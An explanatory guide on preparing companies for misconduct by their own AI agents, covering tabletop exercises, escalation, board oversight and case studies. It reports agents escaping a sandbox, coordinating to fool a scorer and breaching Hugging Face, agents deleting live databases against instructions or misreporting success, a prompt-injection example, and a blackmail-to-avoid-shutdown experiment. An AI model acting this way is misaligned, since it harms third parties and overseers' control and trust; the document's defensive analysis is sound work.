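# Preparing a company for misconduct by its own AI agents: tabletop exercises, escalation, board oversight and checks on security statements

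## What autonomous AI misconduct is and why companies rehearse for it

Companies have begun to hand routine work to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and other software, with little human direction. To answer customers, correct records, write code or compare suppliers' prices, an agent needs access to live systems, and some agents have gone further than anyone authorised. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, as Martin (2026) recounts in *When AI agents go rogue and breach security*. Lawyers, government agencies and directors' organisations now advise deployers (companies that use agents, as distinct from the developers that build the models) to prepare for incidents caused by their own software and to rehearse their response.

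### How an agent differs from ordinary software

A person gives an AI agent a goal and the agent chooses the steps, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote beforehand, in a predictable sequence. The US government's definition covers systems that take in information and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). The agencies use "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

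An agent typically consists of at least one generative model and software that gives the model tools. It also has permissions, usually in the form of a service credential, which is a password, key or token used by software rather than by a person.

*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), an exercise script from Synergetic Solutions, a firm that runs such exercises, provides a good working example. Its fictional company, Ferncliff Bookings, has thirty-five staff and sells reservation software to hotels and hostels. Ferncliff's engineers built an agent called Harbor, which reads support tickets, looks up the customer's data and drafts a reply. For a short list of requests, such as correcting a typo in a guest's name, Harbor makes the change itself. Harbor's credential dates from the prototype and opens every hotel's records on the system, although each ticket concerns only one hotel.

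So the credential allows far more than the task does. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, in Eurasia Review, makes the same point with a purchasing agent that a company allows to compare offers but not to place orders. Whether the agent can place one anyway depends on what the engineers have blocked. Martin therefore suggests that a company listing its agents count any tool that holds a password to a company system, browses the web on someone's behalf or can save files, whatever the vendor calls it. This will include some ordinary software, but it is probably better for an inventory to list too much than too little.

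### Misconduct, and three things people confuse with it

Autonomous AI misconduct is an agent's harmful or unauthorised act that no human instructed. The closest official category is the "control incident", which NIST, NSA and CISA define as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the company's system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking and include unauthorised payments, messages to outside parties and the movement of physical machinery. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

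Misconduct is the wider term. Chen's *Your AI Agents Can Go Rogue Without You Knowing* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that pursues faster response times by sending everyone near-identical canned replies. The agent may not have broken any security control, so the official definition probably excludes this behavior, even though it can harm customers and nobody asked for it.

"Misconduct" here implies neither intent nor legal guilt. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, uses "rogue" in much the same way, for an agent that may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods outside its authority. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable objects to that word in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026). He argues that such systems optimise for the objectives people set, and that talk of rebellion lets vendors and deployers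 blame the agent for poor engineering. His objection to the word is reasonable, but the category is still useful, because an agent can take a shortcut that no engineer foresaw and nobody instructed, and the company has to deal with the result.

Misconduct by an AI agent is sometimes confused with loss of control, which is much more serious. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain a general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent that alters the wrong bookings until an engineer revokes its key has misbehaved, but this is not loss of control.

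The more common confusions are with an attack by outsiders who use AI, with the hijacking of a company's agent, and with a plain software fault. Ferncliff can illustrate all of them:

- Misconduct: a hostel asks Harbor to correct one guest's misspelt name. Harbor finds the same spelling in other hotels' records and changes those as well.
- An outsider attacking with AI: a thief uses an AI tool of his own to find a weak staff password and copies the guest database. Harbor plays no part.
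- An outsider hijacking the agent: someone writes a support ticket containing hidden instructions to send over another hotel's guest list, and Harbor does so. Engineers call this prompt injection. A thief who steals Harbor's credential can do similar damage without touching the agent at all.
- A plain software fault: a programmer mistypes a line in the nightly billing script, and the script charges every hotel twice. It will do so every night until someone corrects the line.

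NIST, NSA and CISA count an AI agent's action as autonomous misconduct only if nobody instructed the agent to take it. Instructions from an adversary also count, so they exclude actions caused by prompt injection or deliberate sabotage of the model. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, criticizes this choice because the scheme doesn't cover companies whose agents are hijacked.

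For a deployer the criticism has some force, because the four cases can look identical at first. In the Synergetic Solutions script, Harbor begins to alter the data of 19 customers. Participants cannot tell whether Harbor is acting on its own, an outsider is using its key or a customer has manipulated it through a ticket, and they have to act before they know. The cause becomes important soon afterwards, because it determines whether investigators should look for an intruder and may determine who pays. Above the Law asks whether an agent's harmful act is a cyber incident, a professional liability issue or an operational failure, and doubts that existing insurance policies give a straightforward answer.

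### Response plans, tabletop exercises and the board

An incident response plan tells staff in writing how to detect, contain and recover from an incident. Frantz Ward's *Governance First* uses the same definition but says "cyberattack" instead of "incident", and most companies wrote their plans with an attacker in mind. In *AI Agents Are Learning to Skirt the Rules* (Glinska, 2026), Gavin Aydelotte, whose company sells tests of AI models, says that models can do things nobody asked them to do and that most risk programmes have no category for this. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but public bodies have reached a similar view. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, finds that existing response frameworks do not adequately cover systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. It also warns that a company that cannot tell how far the trouble extends may end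 up switching everything off.

Martin says a plan for agents should state who decides that an incident has occurred, when the company must notify others, whether its insurance covers activity that its own systems started, and how long it keeps records of what a tool did.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which the people who would handle an incident talk through an unfolding scenario without touching any live systems. A session can be short. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. At Ferncliff the participants are the head of engineering, the engineer who owns Harbor, another engineer, the heads of support and product, and the chief executive. Under the ground rules, they keep the response plan open and answer with the people and tools they have today. They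 are not graded. Some reports in the scenario will turn out to be wrong, as in real incidents, but the facilitator never misleads anyone.

The board of directors has a different job from the people in that room. Managers run the company, which includes writing the plan, choosing the agents and stopping them when necessary. Directors appoint and supervise the managers, and are legally expected to oversee major risks. Giving engineers orders during an incident is outside that role. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* says a board should make sure that controls exist in practice as well as on paper, through internal audits, independent assessments or compliance tests.

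### How the advice changed

Early exercises covered threats to AI systems, not misconduct by them. SecurityWeek reported that CISA's first AI tabletop exercise brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft facility in Virginia to work on incidents that endanger an AI system or the information on it.

The law firm Robinson+Cole took up the idea for companies in August 2024 on its blog, Data Privacy and Security Insider. *Now Is the Time to Schedule a Tabletop Exercise on AI* (2024) recommends a scenario about the use of AI inside the organisation, but doesn't specify what should go wrong or who should be at fault. It presents the exercise partly as a way to show reluctant executives why they need a governance programme.

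In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that an outside group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool for espionage. It said the AI carried out some 80 to 90 percent of the operational work while humans picked the targets. Five days later, *Anthropic Reports First Known AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, by three lawyers at the firm Lowenstein Sandler (Mushahwar, Overton and Wagner, 2025), advised companies to rehearse an AI-driven attack within 30 days, using that campaign as the scenario.

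By March 2026 attention was shifting to companies' own agents. Chen warned that these could do serious harm without malicious intent, and recommended regular simulations. A day later the National Association of Corporate Directors published *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* (Brown, 2026). Brown, a security adviser at Microsoft who sits on several boards, argued that AI incidents do not look like cybersecurity incidents and that boards may be rehearsing for the wrong kind. After an AI system does something harmful, he expects people to ask directors why the company allowed it to act that way, rather than how fast the company responded. In May the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on agents. Its five types of risk include the agent's own behaviour, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*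 (Edwards, 2026). On the Australian Signals Directorate's page for the guidance, the agencies also ask organisations to consider whether something simpler than an agent would do the job at lower risk, a suggestion that rarely appears in the law firms' lists.

Alston & Bird completed the turn on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of the firm's advisory concerns computer-crime law, but it closes with six steps for companies:

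1. Keep an inventory of AI systems and agents, including those that staff use without approval.
2. Set rules for how agents enter the company, what they can reach, what they may do and how staff monitor them.
3. Maintain meaningful human oversight, with the discipline that applies to privileged users.
4. Document each agent's authority, the tests it has undergone and the decisions about it.
5. Preserve logs of prompts, tool use, approvals and security alerts that an auditor could follow.
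6. Hold rogue-agent tabletop exercises with legal, security, engineering, privacy and executive staff.

The scenarios for that last step include an agent that exceeds its authority, enters a third party's systems or misuses credentials. None of them requires an outsider. NIST, NSA and CISA followed in October with practices that include drills, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. In November, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST may split its revised response guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

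It is harder to say how worried an ordinary company should be. Alston & Bird treats a rogue agent as a matter of when rather than if, but the evidence does not establish that. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 disclosed cases at four developers between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party, but all of them arose in training or evaluation. In one British government test, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review's writer cautions that this is not a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), industry executives likewise doubted that the developers' cases apply broadly to other businesses, though they thought the lessons did. The case for rehearsal rests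 less on how often misconduct is known to occur than on the access companies have already given their agents, and a discussion takes only an hour or two.

### Four preparations

Rehearsal is the first of four preparations a deployer can make. It works poorly without the second, which is deciding in advance who must be told about an agent's misconduct and who may stop the agent. Brown asks boards to put thresholds for these decisions in writing, because an ambiguous failure is easy to overlook.

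The third is to give the board an accurate picture of the risk, including where the exercises went badly. The fourth is to have lawyers and engineers check together what the company tells outsiders about its AI security. Ferncliff, for example, wrote a policy for an outside security audit under which service credentials expire every ninety days. Nobody added Harbor's credential to the list, and it still worked eight months after launch. A lawyer reading the policy would have found nothing wrong with it, and an engineer looking at the credential might not have known that the company had promised anything.

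## Three views of how a company should prepare

Advisers would disagree about what Ferncliff should do first. Some would narrow Harbor's credential to one hotel at a time, put it on the ninety-day list and keep the existing response plan. Others would point out that the plan has no rule for when an engineer should escalate an agent's odd behaviour to the chief executive. Still others would have someone switch Harbor off in the middle of a job and watch what happens.

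The three views differ mainly in emphasis, and several of the firms and writers below give advice that fits more than one. Nearly all of them sell something that their advice makes more attractive. But they disagree about what companies most lack, and a small company with only one afternoon to prepare has to choose between the views.

### Agents as ordinary cyber risk

An agent can do damage only through accounts, keys and network connections, which security teams have decades of experience limiting. In Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?*, a practitioner whose firm tests clients' defences by breaking in with permission argues that "an AI exploiting an unpatched server is still exploiting an unpatched server". (Petrov was the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983.) He expects headlines about AI to distract security chiefs,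 and he expects vendors to offer products that promise protection from it.

Wayne Anderson, a managing director at the accounting and consulting firm BDO USA, told Cyber Security News that the Hugging Face intrusion doesn't create any really new responsibilities. He would start by asking how fast a company finds weaknesses, installs updates and investigates alerts. Next, he says, each agent should have its own part of the network, its own identity and a list of actions that need authorisation. He also wants the company to know how it will keep serving customers while an agent is switched off, which is an ordinary business continuity question.

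Anderson says security teams once had a month to fix a flaw, but an attacker with AI may make several moves within a minute, so he doesn't claim that the old routines are fast enough. Some limits therefore have to work automatically, and staff will have to put up with more false alarms.

In a June 2026 alert for company legal departments, the law firm Covington recommends adding AI controls to existing structures for cybersecurity, business continuity, insider threats and human resources. It notes that New York's financial regulator had already told firms to consider AI risks under existing cybersecurity rules. It says a response plan needs a quicker first assessment, faster decisions on containment and a way to alert senior people before the facts are settled. The alert predates the Hugging Face intrusion and mostly concerns outsiders and employees who misuse AI, so it only indirectly supports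 using existing structures to handle an agent's own misconduct. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security sells tools for monitoring agents, also offers only indirect support. He says in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that existing defences still work, but he is talking about attacks from outside.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that sells training and certificates in cloud security, makes a more direct recommendation. It gathered nearly 700 chief information security officers to discuss the intrusion, and more than 50 security leaders contributed to its briefing. According to Help Net Security, the briefing advises companies to govern agents as "privileged workloads with named human accountability". A workload is a running program together with the computing resources it uses, and a privileged one has access that could do serious harm. Security teams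 already know how to restrict such programs, log what they do and hold someone responsible for them. A commentator in CX Today's *Security Industry Warns OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Marks Beginning of the ‘Auto-Hacking’ Era* also wants companies to treat agents as privileged identities, because AI carries out familiar attack steps at greater volume without needing new ones.

When Bernard Montel complained to TechRadar about the word "rogue", he put the blame back on the people who built and configured the system. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a similar point about the Hugging Face case in remarks published in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026), saying that people had decided to switch off specific safeguards. Montel's employer, Tenable, sells software that finds security weaknesses, so it benefits from a diagnosis of poor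 engineering, though the diagnosis may still be right.

A large practical advantage of this view is that limits on access work before anyone knows the cause of an incident. If Harbor's key gives access only to the data of the hotel named in the ticket, nobody using it can alter the data of 19 customers, whether Harbor has misread its task, followed hidden instructions or had its key stolen.

However, the Cloud Security Alliance itself concluded that conventional controls are necessary but not enough against a system that will try any available path to its goal. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that had no fix yet, so quick patching would not have closed it.

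### AI incidents as a kind of their own

When Harbor uses a valid key to change the wrong records, there is no intruder, stolen password or malicious software, and a monitoring tool may not distinguish the change from Harbor's normal work. A company could have good security and still have nobody responsible for deciding that something has gone wrong.

For this reason Brown wants boards to prepare for AI incidents separately. A company needs a record of who approved what so that it can explain afterwards why it let a system act as it did. According to the key points that the National Association of Corporate Directors published with his article, boards should choose a committee with the authority and technical expertise to oversee an incident. Exercises should then test whether the escalation triggers work, how the committee decides and whether the paperwork is ready.

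Morrison Foerster fills in much of the detail. It suggests the following triggers for telling the board:

- a significant incident
- an inquiry from a regulator
- material harm to customers
- a major failure of a model
- the deployment of a high-risk system

The firm also advises companies to name an executive accountable for AI risk, form a group from legal, security, privacy, product and other departments, and consider writing AI oversight into a board committee's charter. It suggests exercises on leaked data, harmful hallucinations (false output presented as fact), a vendor's failure and the abuse of a model. A company that rehearses only ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock its data and demand payment, would not practise responding to hallucinations.

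None of the four quite covers an agent that exceeds its authority, perhaps because the firm was writing in March. The exercises that the Cloud Security Alliance proposed in July come closer. They include a company's own agent attacking a third party, several serious breaches at once, and a sudden surge in the use of tokens, the units of text by which AI providers usually charge. In another, AI models refuse to help investigators analyse malicious code, as happened to Hugging Face's own team. Help Net Security reports that the alliance also wants separate capabilities for responding when an AI attacks the company and when the company's AI attacks somebody else. This is probably the best support for separate scenarios, since it comes from security chiefs, who might have been expected to say that their existing plans were enough.

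Most of the people who make this case advise directors, so they may have an interest in finding more for directors to do. Brown's employer, Microsoft, sells both agents and security software. The directors' association made most of his article available only to paying members. Morrison Foerster's alert also advertised a tabletop event at its Palo Alto office. Still, the firm tells boards to govern AI through their existing compliance and risk framework rather than a separate AI bureaucracy. Covington suggests that companies might write a playbook specifically for AI incidents, so the two firms' positions are closer than their starting points imply.

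### Tests before paper

Ferncliff discovered Harbor's overdue credential because someone tried using it, and would probably not have found it by discussing its policy. People who hold the third view think such gaps are normal in corporate safeguards, and that directors should ask for test results before they trust a plan.

Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who runs an AI governance network called Alpha, blamed the Hugging Face intrusion on governance that relies on "documentation, static settings and occasional reviews", as Governance Intelligence reported. David Buckley, a professor of cyber-security at Loughborough University and one of the few people in this debate with no obvious product to sell, concluded that assumptions about containment must be much stronger than assumptions about whether a model will obey.

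Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist and chief executive of the consultancy Disaster Avoidance Experts, wrote *The Board's Next AI Question: Show Me the Stop-Test Evidence* as a guest post for The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of directors and officers and the insurance that covers it. His argument is easier to follow in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026), a column for telecoms operators. He would withdraw a test agent's permission halfway through a harmless task and have someone check independently that the queued and delegated work stopped as well. He does not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof, and if the test fails, he wants the company to make repairs before it gives the agent more access. His broadband example is imaginary, and he does not cite an operator that has run the drill.

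Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues for a stricter standard, under which an agent gets no access to any system until the organisation is sure it will obey an order to stop. By that standard, Harbor should never have gone live. The article, which is aimed especially at national security and critical infrastructure, also recommends testing agents in teams, since tests of single agents can miss what several can do together.

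Companies that serve boards have taken up the same theme. *When AI agents become the threat actor* (Schindlinger, 2026) asks whether a company has tried its controls under realistic conditions or has only written them down. Schindlinger works for the research arm of Diligent, which sells software to boards. She also reports that Chenxi Wang, an investor and director, advises boards to ask whether the response plan includes a kill switch that works while the agent is running. Corporate Board Member's *Beyond The Sandbox* calls a policy useless without physical evidence and active oversight.

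In September OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a closed training environment, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). A deployer should hesitate to assume that it would be faster with a model it did not build. But an agent like Harbor, which depends on one key that an engineer can revoke, may be much easier to stop than a frontier model in training, and Ferncliff could find out in a few minutes whether it is.

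### What all three accept

Under all three views, a company has to know which agents it has. Corporate Board Member recommends a register that lists each agent's owner, capabilities, risks and risk tier, and Morrison Foerster and the Cloud Security Alliance also start with an inventory. A named person should answer for each agent, and someone must be able to stop it. The agent should have no more access than its task requires, and a human should approve irreversible actions, such as large payments or deletions. Few supporters of any view would skip rehearsing the response altogether, but they disagree about what counts as a rehearsal.

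All three views allow companies to keep using agents. Tsipursky thinks that modest uses, such as summarising network outages, may win wider trust because the agent can do so little, and that successful tests should justify wider permissions.

The Cloud Security Alliance's programme comes closest to combining the three views. It recommends that in the first week a company appoint a response team with an executive owner, list its high-risk agents, block their unapproved outgoing connections, and fit the riskiest with an independent emergency shutdown. Within a month, the company would test whether it can restore its systems quickly from clean copies. The tabletop exercise can wait until later in the quarter. A firm of thirty-five people could hardly do all this on schedule, but the order is sensible, because the exercise is more useful once the company has a working emergency shutdown to discuss.

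### Where they part

Five disagreements remain, and each affects what a company should do.

1. Is this a new kind of incident? Anderson thinks better security routines will largely cover it, while Brown thinks that rehearsing a cyberattack prepares directors for the wrong event. Much depends on whether an agent's misconduct sets off the alarms that a company already has.

2. Does discussion prepare people? Covington recommends tabletop exercises, preferably under legal privilege, which can keep conversations with lawyers confidential and so help people speak openly. Tsipursky wants to see an agent stopped. If incidents go badly because people hesitate or don't know whom to call, talking should help. If they go badly because the off switch doesn't work, it won't.

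3. Who may stop an agent? Anderson compares agents to dangerous factory machines, which a specific list of people may shut down without asking the chief executive. The answer is less clear when the agent comes inside purchased software, and IT Brew asks whether the decision then belongs to the vendor or to the customer's chief information officer. There is also a dispute about how readily anyone should use the switch. The security company Check Point calls it a last resort in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish article, because a shutdown also interrupts useful work. It would stop a hijacked agent automatically but steer an overzealous one back to its task. Its evidence comes from its own laboratory experiments, and in the first minutes a company may be unable to tell which kind of agent it has.

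4. How much must a board see? Morrison Foerster suggests regular reports, often quarterly, on deployments, incidents and overdue repairs, whereas Schindlinger and Tsipursky would put test evidence in front of directors. Stephen Hourigan, whose guest post also appeared on The D&O Diary, argues that claims against directors grow more severe with the delay between the first warning inside a company and its arrival at the board. He was writing about companies in general, but if he is right, a quarterly report could be thorough and still come too late.

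5. What may the company claim? Covington warns public companies against describing a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised. People who put testing first would presumably go further, and would not let a company tell customers that it can stop its agents until it has stopped one.

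## How agent misconduct has differed from an ordinary cyberattack

By late 2026 there were enough documented cases to test the disagreement between Anderson and Brown over whether an agent's misconduct is a new kind of incident. The case with the fullest record is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers have each described from their own evidence.

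### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. ExploitGym is a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to turn a known security flaw into a working attack. The agent proves that it got in by producing the flag, a piece of text hidden in each target program. OpenAI ran the exercises in sandboxes, computing environments that are supposed to be sealed off from other systems and the internet. It ran them without the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking requests, to see the models' full ability.

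Some of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them, and that 93 percent of the exercises the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid but with free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the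 two models under investigation. The researchers acknowledge that it made errors and that they couldn't rule out deception. About 95 percent of the attacking agents used the other model, an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

### The warnings before the intrusion

In May, during training, an agent missing a file left a request for it in a store of software packages that OpenAI's agents shared. Other agents found the request and began leaving their own notes, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. By 26 May some of them had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time, but OpenAI reports no intervention.

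On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store to post messages to each other. The on-call staff said the test did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before.

The agents then used the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the store. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and installed a fresh copy, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. This was a competent response to a compromised server, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. Testing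 resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. A deployer can learn more from the second failure, because in June and July the alarms worked and people investigated them.

### What the agents did in July

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible exercise asked for help in the new package store. Within three hours, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages there, and they soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag, so hundreds of agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer rather than simply submitting the flags. As far as Wijk and colleagues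 could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Agents suspected that files on the site would show how the scorer worked, or contain solutions. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Early the next morning an agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal files, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands on one of those servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access to several groups of servers. OpenAI found that they had run code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network and messaging system.

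Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority took no part. But of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined.

Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The company said in a later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests and their solutions.

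### Who noticed, and how they identified the agents

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to sort security signals, and several of those signals together revealed the break-in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described an attack by an autonomous agent system and said it didn't know which model was behind it. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

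On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI's own alarm went off at midday (UTC) on 19 July over a different problem: agents were now breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. In the roughly five and a half hours before responders began stopping the test runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside storage account. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

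It took nine days from the first breach of Hugging Face's servers to establish whose agents were responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found one more copy running.

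The attack also involved a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. On 9 July agents got into an application that the customer was running there, and they later used it as a convenient base for attacking Hugging Face. The customer had nothing else of use to them. Modal's technology chief told Reuters, in remarks that Willison quotes, that the customer had left the application open for anyone on the internet to run code, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

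### Cases at other developers

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the tests were misconfigured and that the breaches dated back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. This is a low rate of breaches per run, but a busy company can accumulate many runs.

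The UK AI Security Institute ran the 122 British tests mentioned earlier. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's incident report as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, so the habit probably isn't unique to OpenAI's training. In separate cyber tests, the institute found that five leading models tried to cheat at rates of 8 to 14 percent, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Cheating on a test is much less serious than entering someone else's system, but OpenAI's agents entered someone else's system in order to cheat.

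### Cases at companies that use agents

The known incidents outside the developers' laboratories are smaller. Most involve lost data, and the best accounts come from the people who lost it.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

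Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, sells software to car rental businesses. In April 2026 he wrote that a coding agent working in a test environment had hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found a key in an unrelated file. Someone had created the key to manage web addresses, but it could do far more. In nine seconds, the agent used it to delete the live database and the backups stored beside it. Harbor's fictional credential also allows more than its purpose requires.

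At Meta, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The Information reported in March 2026 that the agent posted an answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and there was no security control to stop it from reaching an employee, who followed it and exposed sensitive data for about two hours to staff who weren't authorised to see it.

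In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded, and the files overwrote one another.

Lemkin and Crane each published his agent's apology and its explanation of what it had done. These explanations are poor evidence of cause, because a model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer whether or not that answer is right. Both men's accounts are also one-sided, since each was in dispute with a supplier when he wrote. Still, the deletions are not in doubt, and they happened with commercial products in everyday use.

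### A laboratory experiment on motive

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an experiment testing whether a model would act against the company it worked for. It gave each of 16 models, from several developers, control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model had a goal that conflicted with the company's new strategy. It read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody suggested using the affair to prevent the shutdown.

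The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Instructions not to behave this way reduced the rates, but not to zero.

The scenario left the models few other options, and the researchers knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55 percent of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, but only 6.5 percent of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test. That counts against the idea that the models were just playing along with a test, although a model's remarks about its situation may be unreliable. All of these models are now old.

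Gomez (2025) reran the blackmail scenario with ten models in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*. Without countermeasures, the average blackmail rate was about 39 percent, lower than the headline figures. The rate fell to about 1 percent when the model could report its concern to an outside body that guaranteed a pause and an independent review.

Unlike in the experiment, no agent in the later incidents described above was trying to save itself. Some agents on OpenAI's message board deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their own exercise, to obtain information for the others. But in both the experiment and the incidents, agents pursued their goals by means their instructions ruled out.

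### Comparison with an outside attack

The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, whereas an outside attacker usually wants money, secrets or disruption. OpenAI emphasises the agents' search for ready-made solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think that most were looking for information about the scorer. The two accounts are compatible, since an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The researchers had no time to check these classifications. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but the company still had to rebuild servers and replace credentials.

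This difference in motive is well supported, and it affects how investigators should search. Someone looking for a thief would start with the most valuable data, but these agents went for whatever seemed relevant to their exercise. The incidents also show that written instructions give little protection. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part, and a third carried on but avoided deleting anything. Lemkin's instruction to stop making changes also failed.

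The use of valid credentials does less to distinguish agent misconduct from an ordinary cyberattack, because criminals also log in with stolen passwords. The intrusion looked much like any other to Hugging Face, with the intruder using exposed credentials and software flaws and moving from one server to the next. The main difference is inside the company that runs the agent. PocketOS's agent used a working key from the company's own files, and OpenAI's agents built their first message board with a credential that OpenAI had given them. As with Harbor, such use may not set off an alarm.

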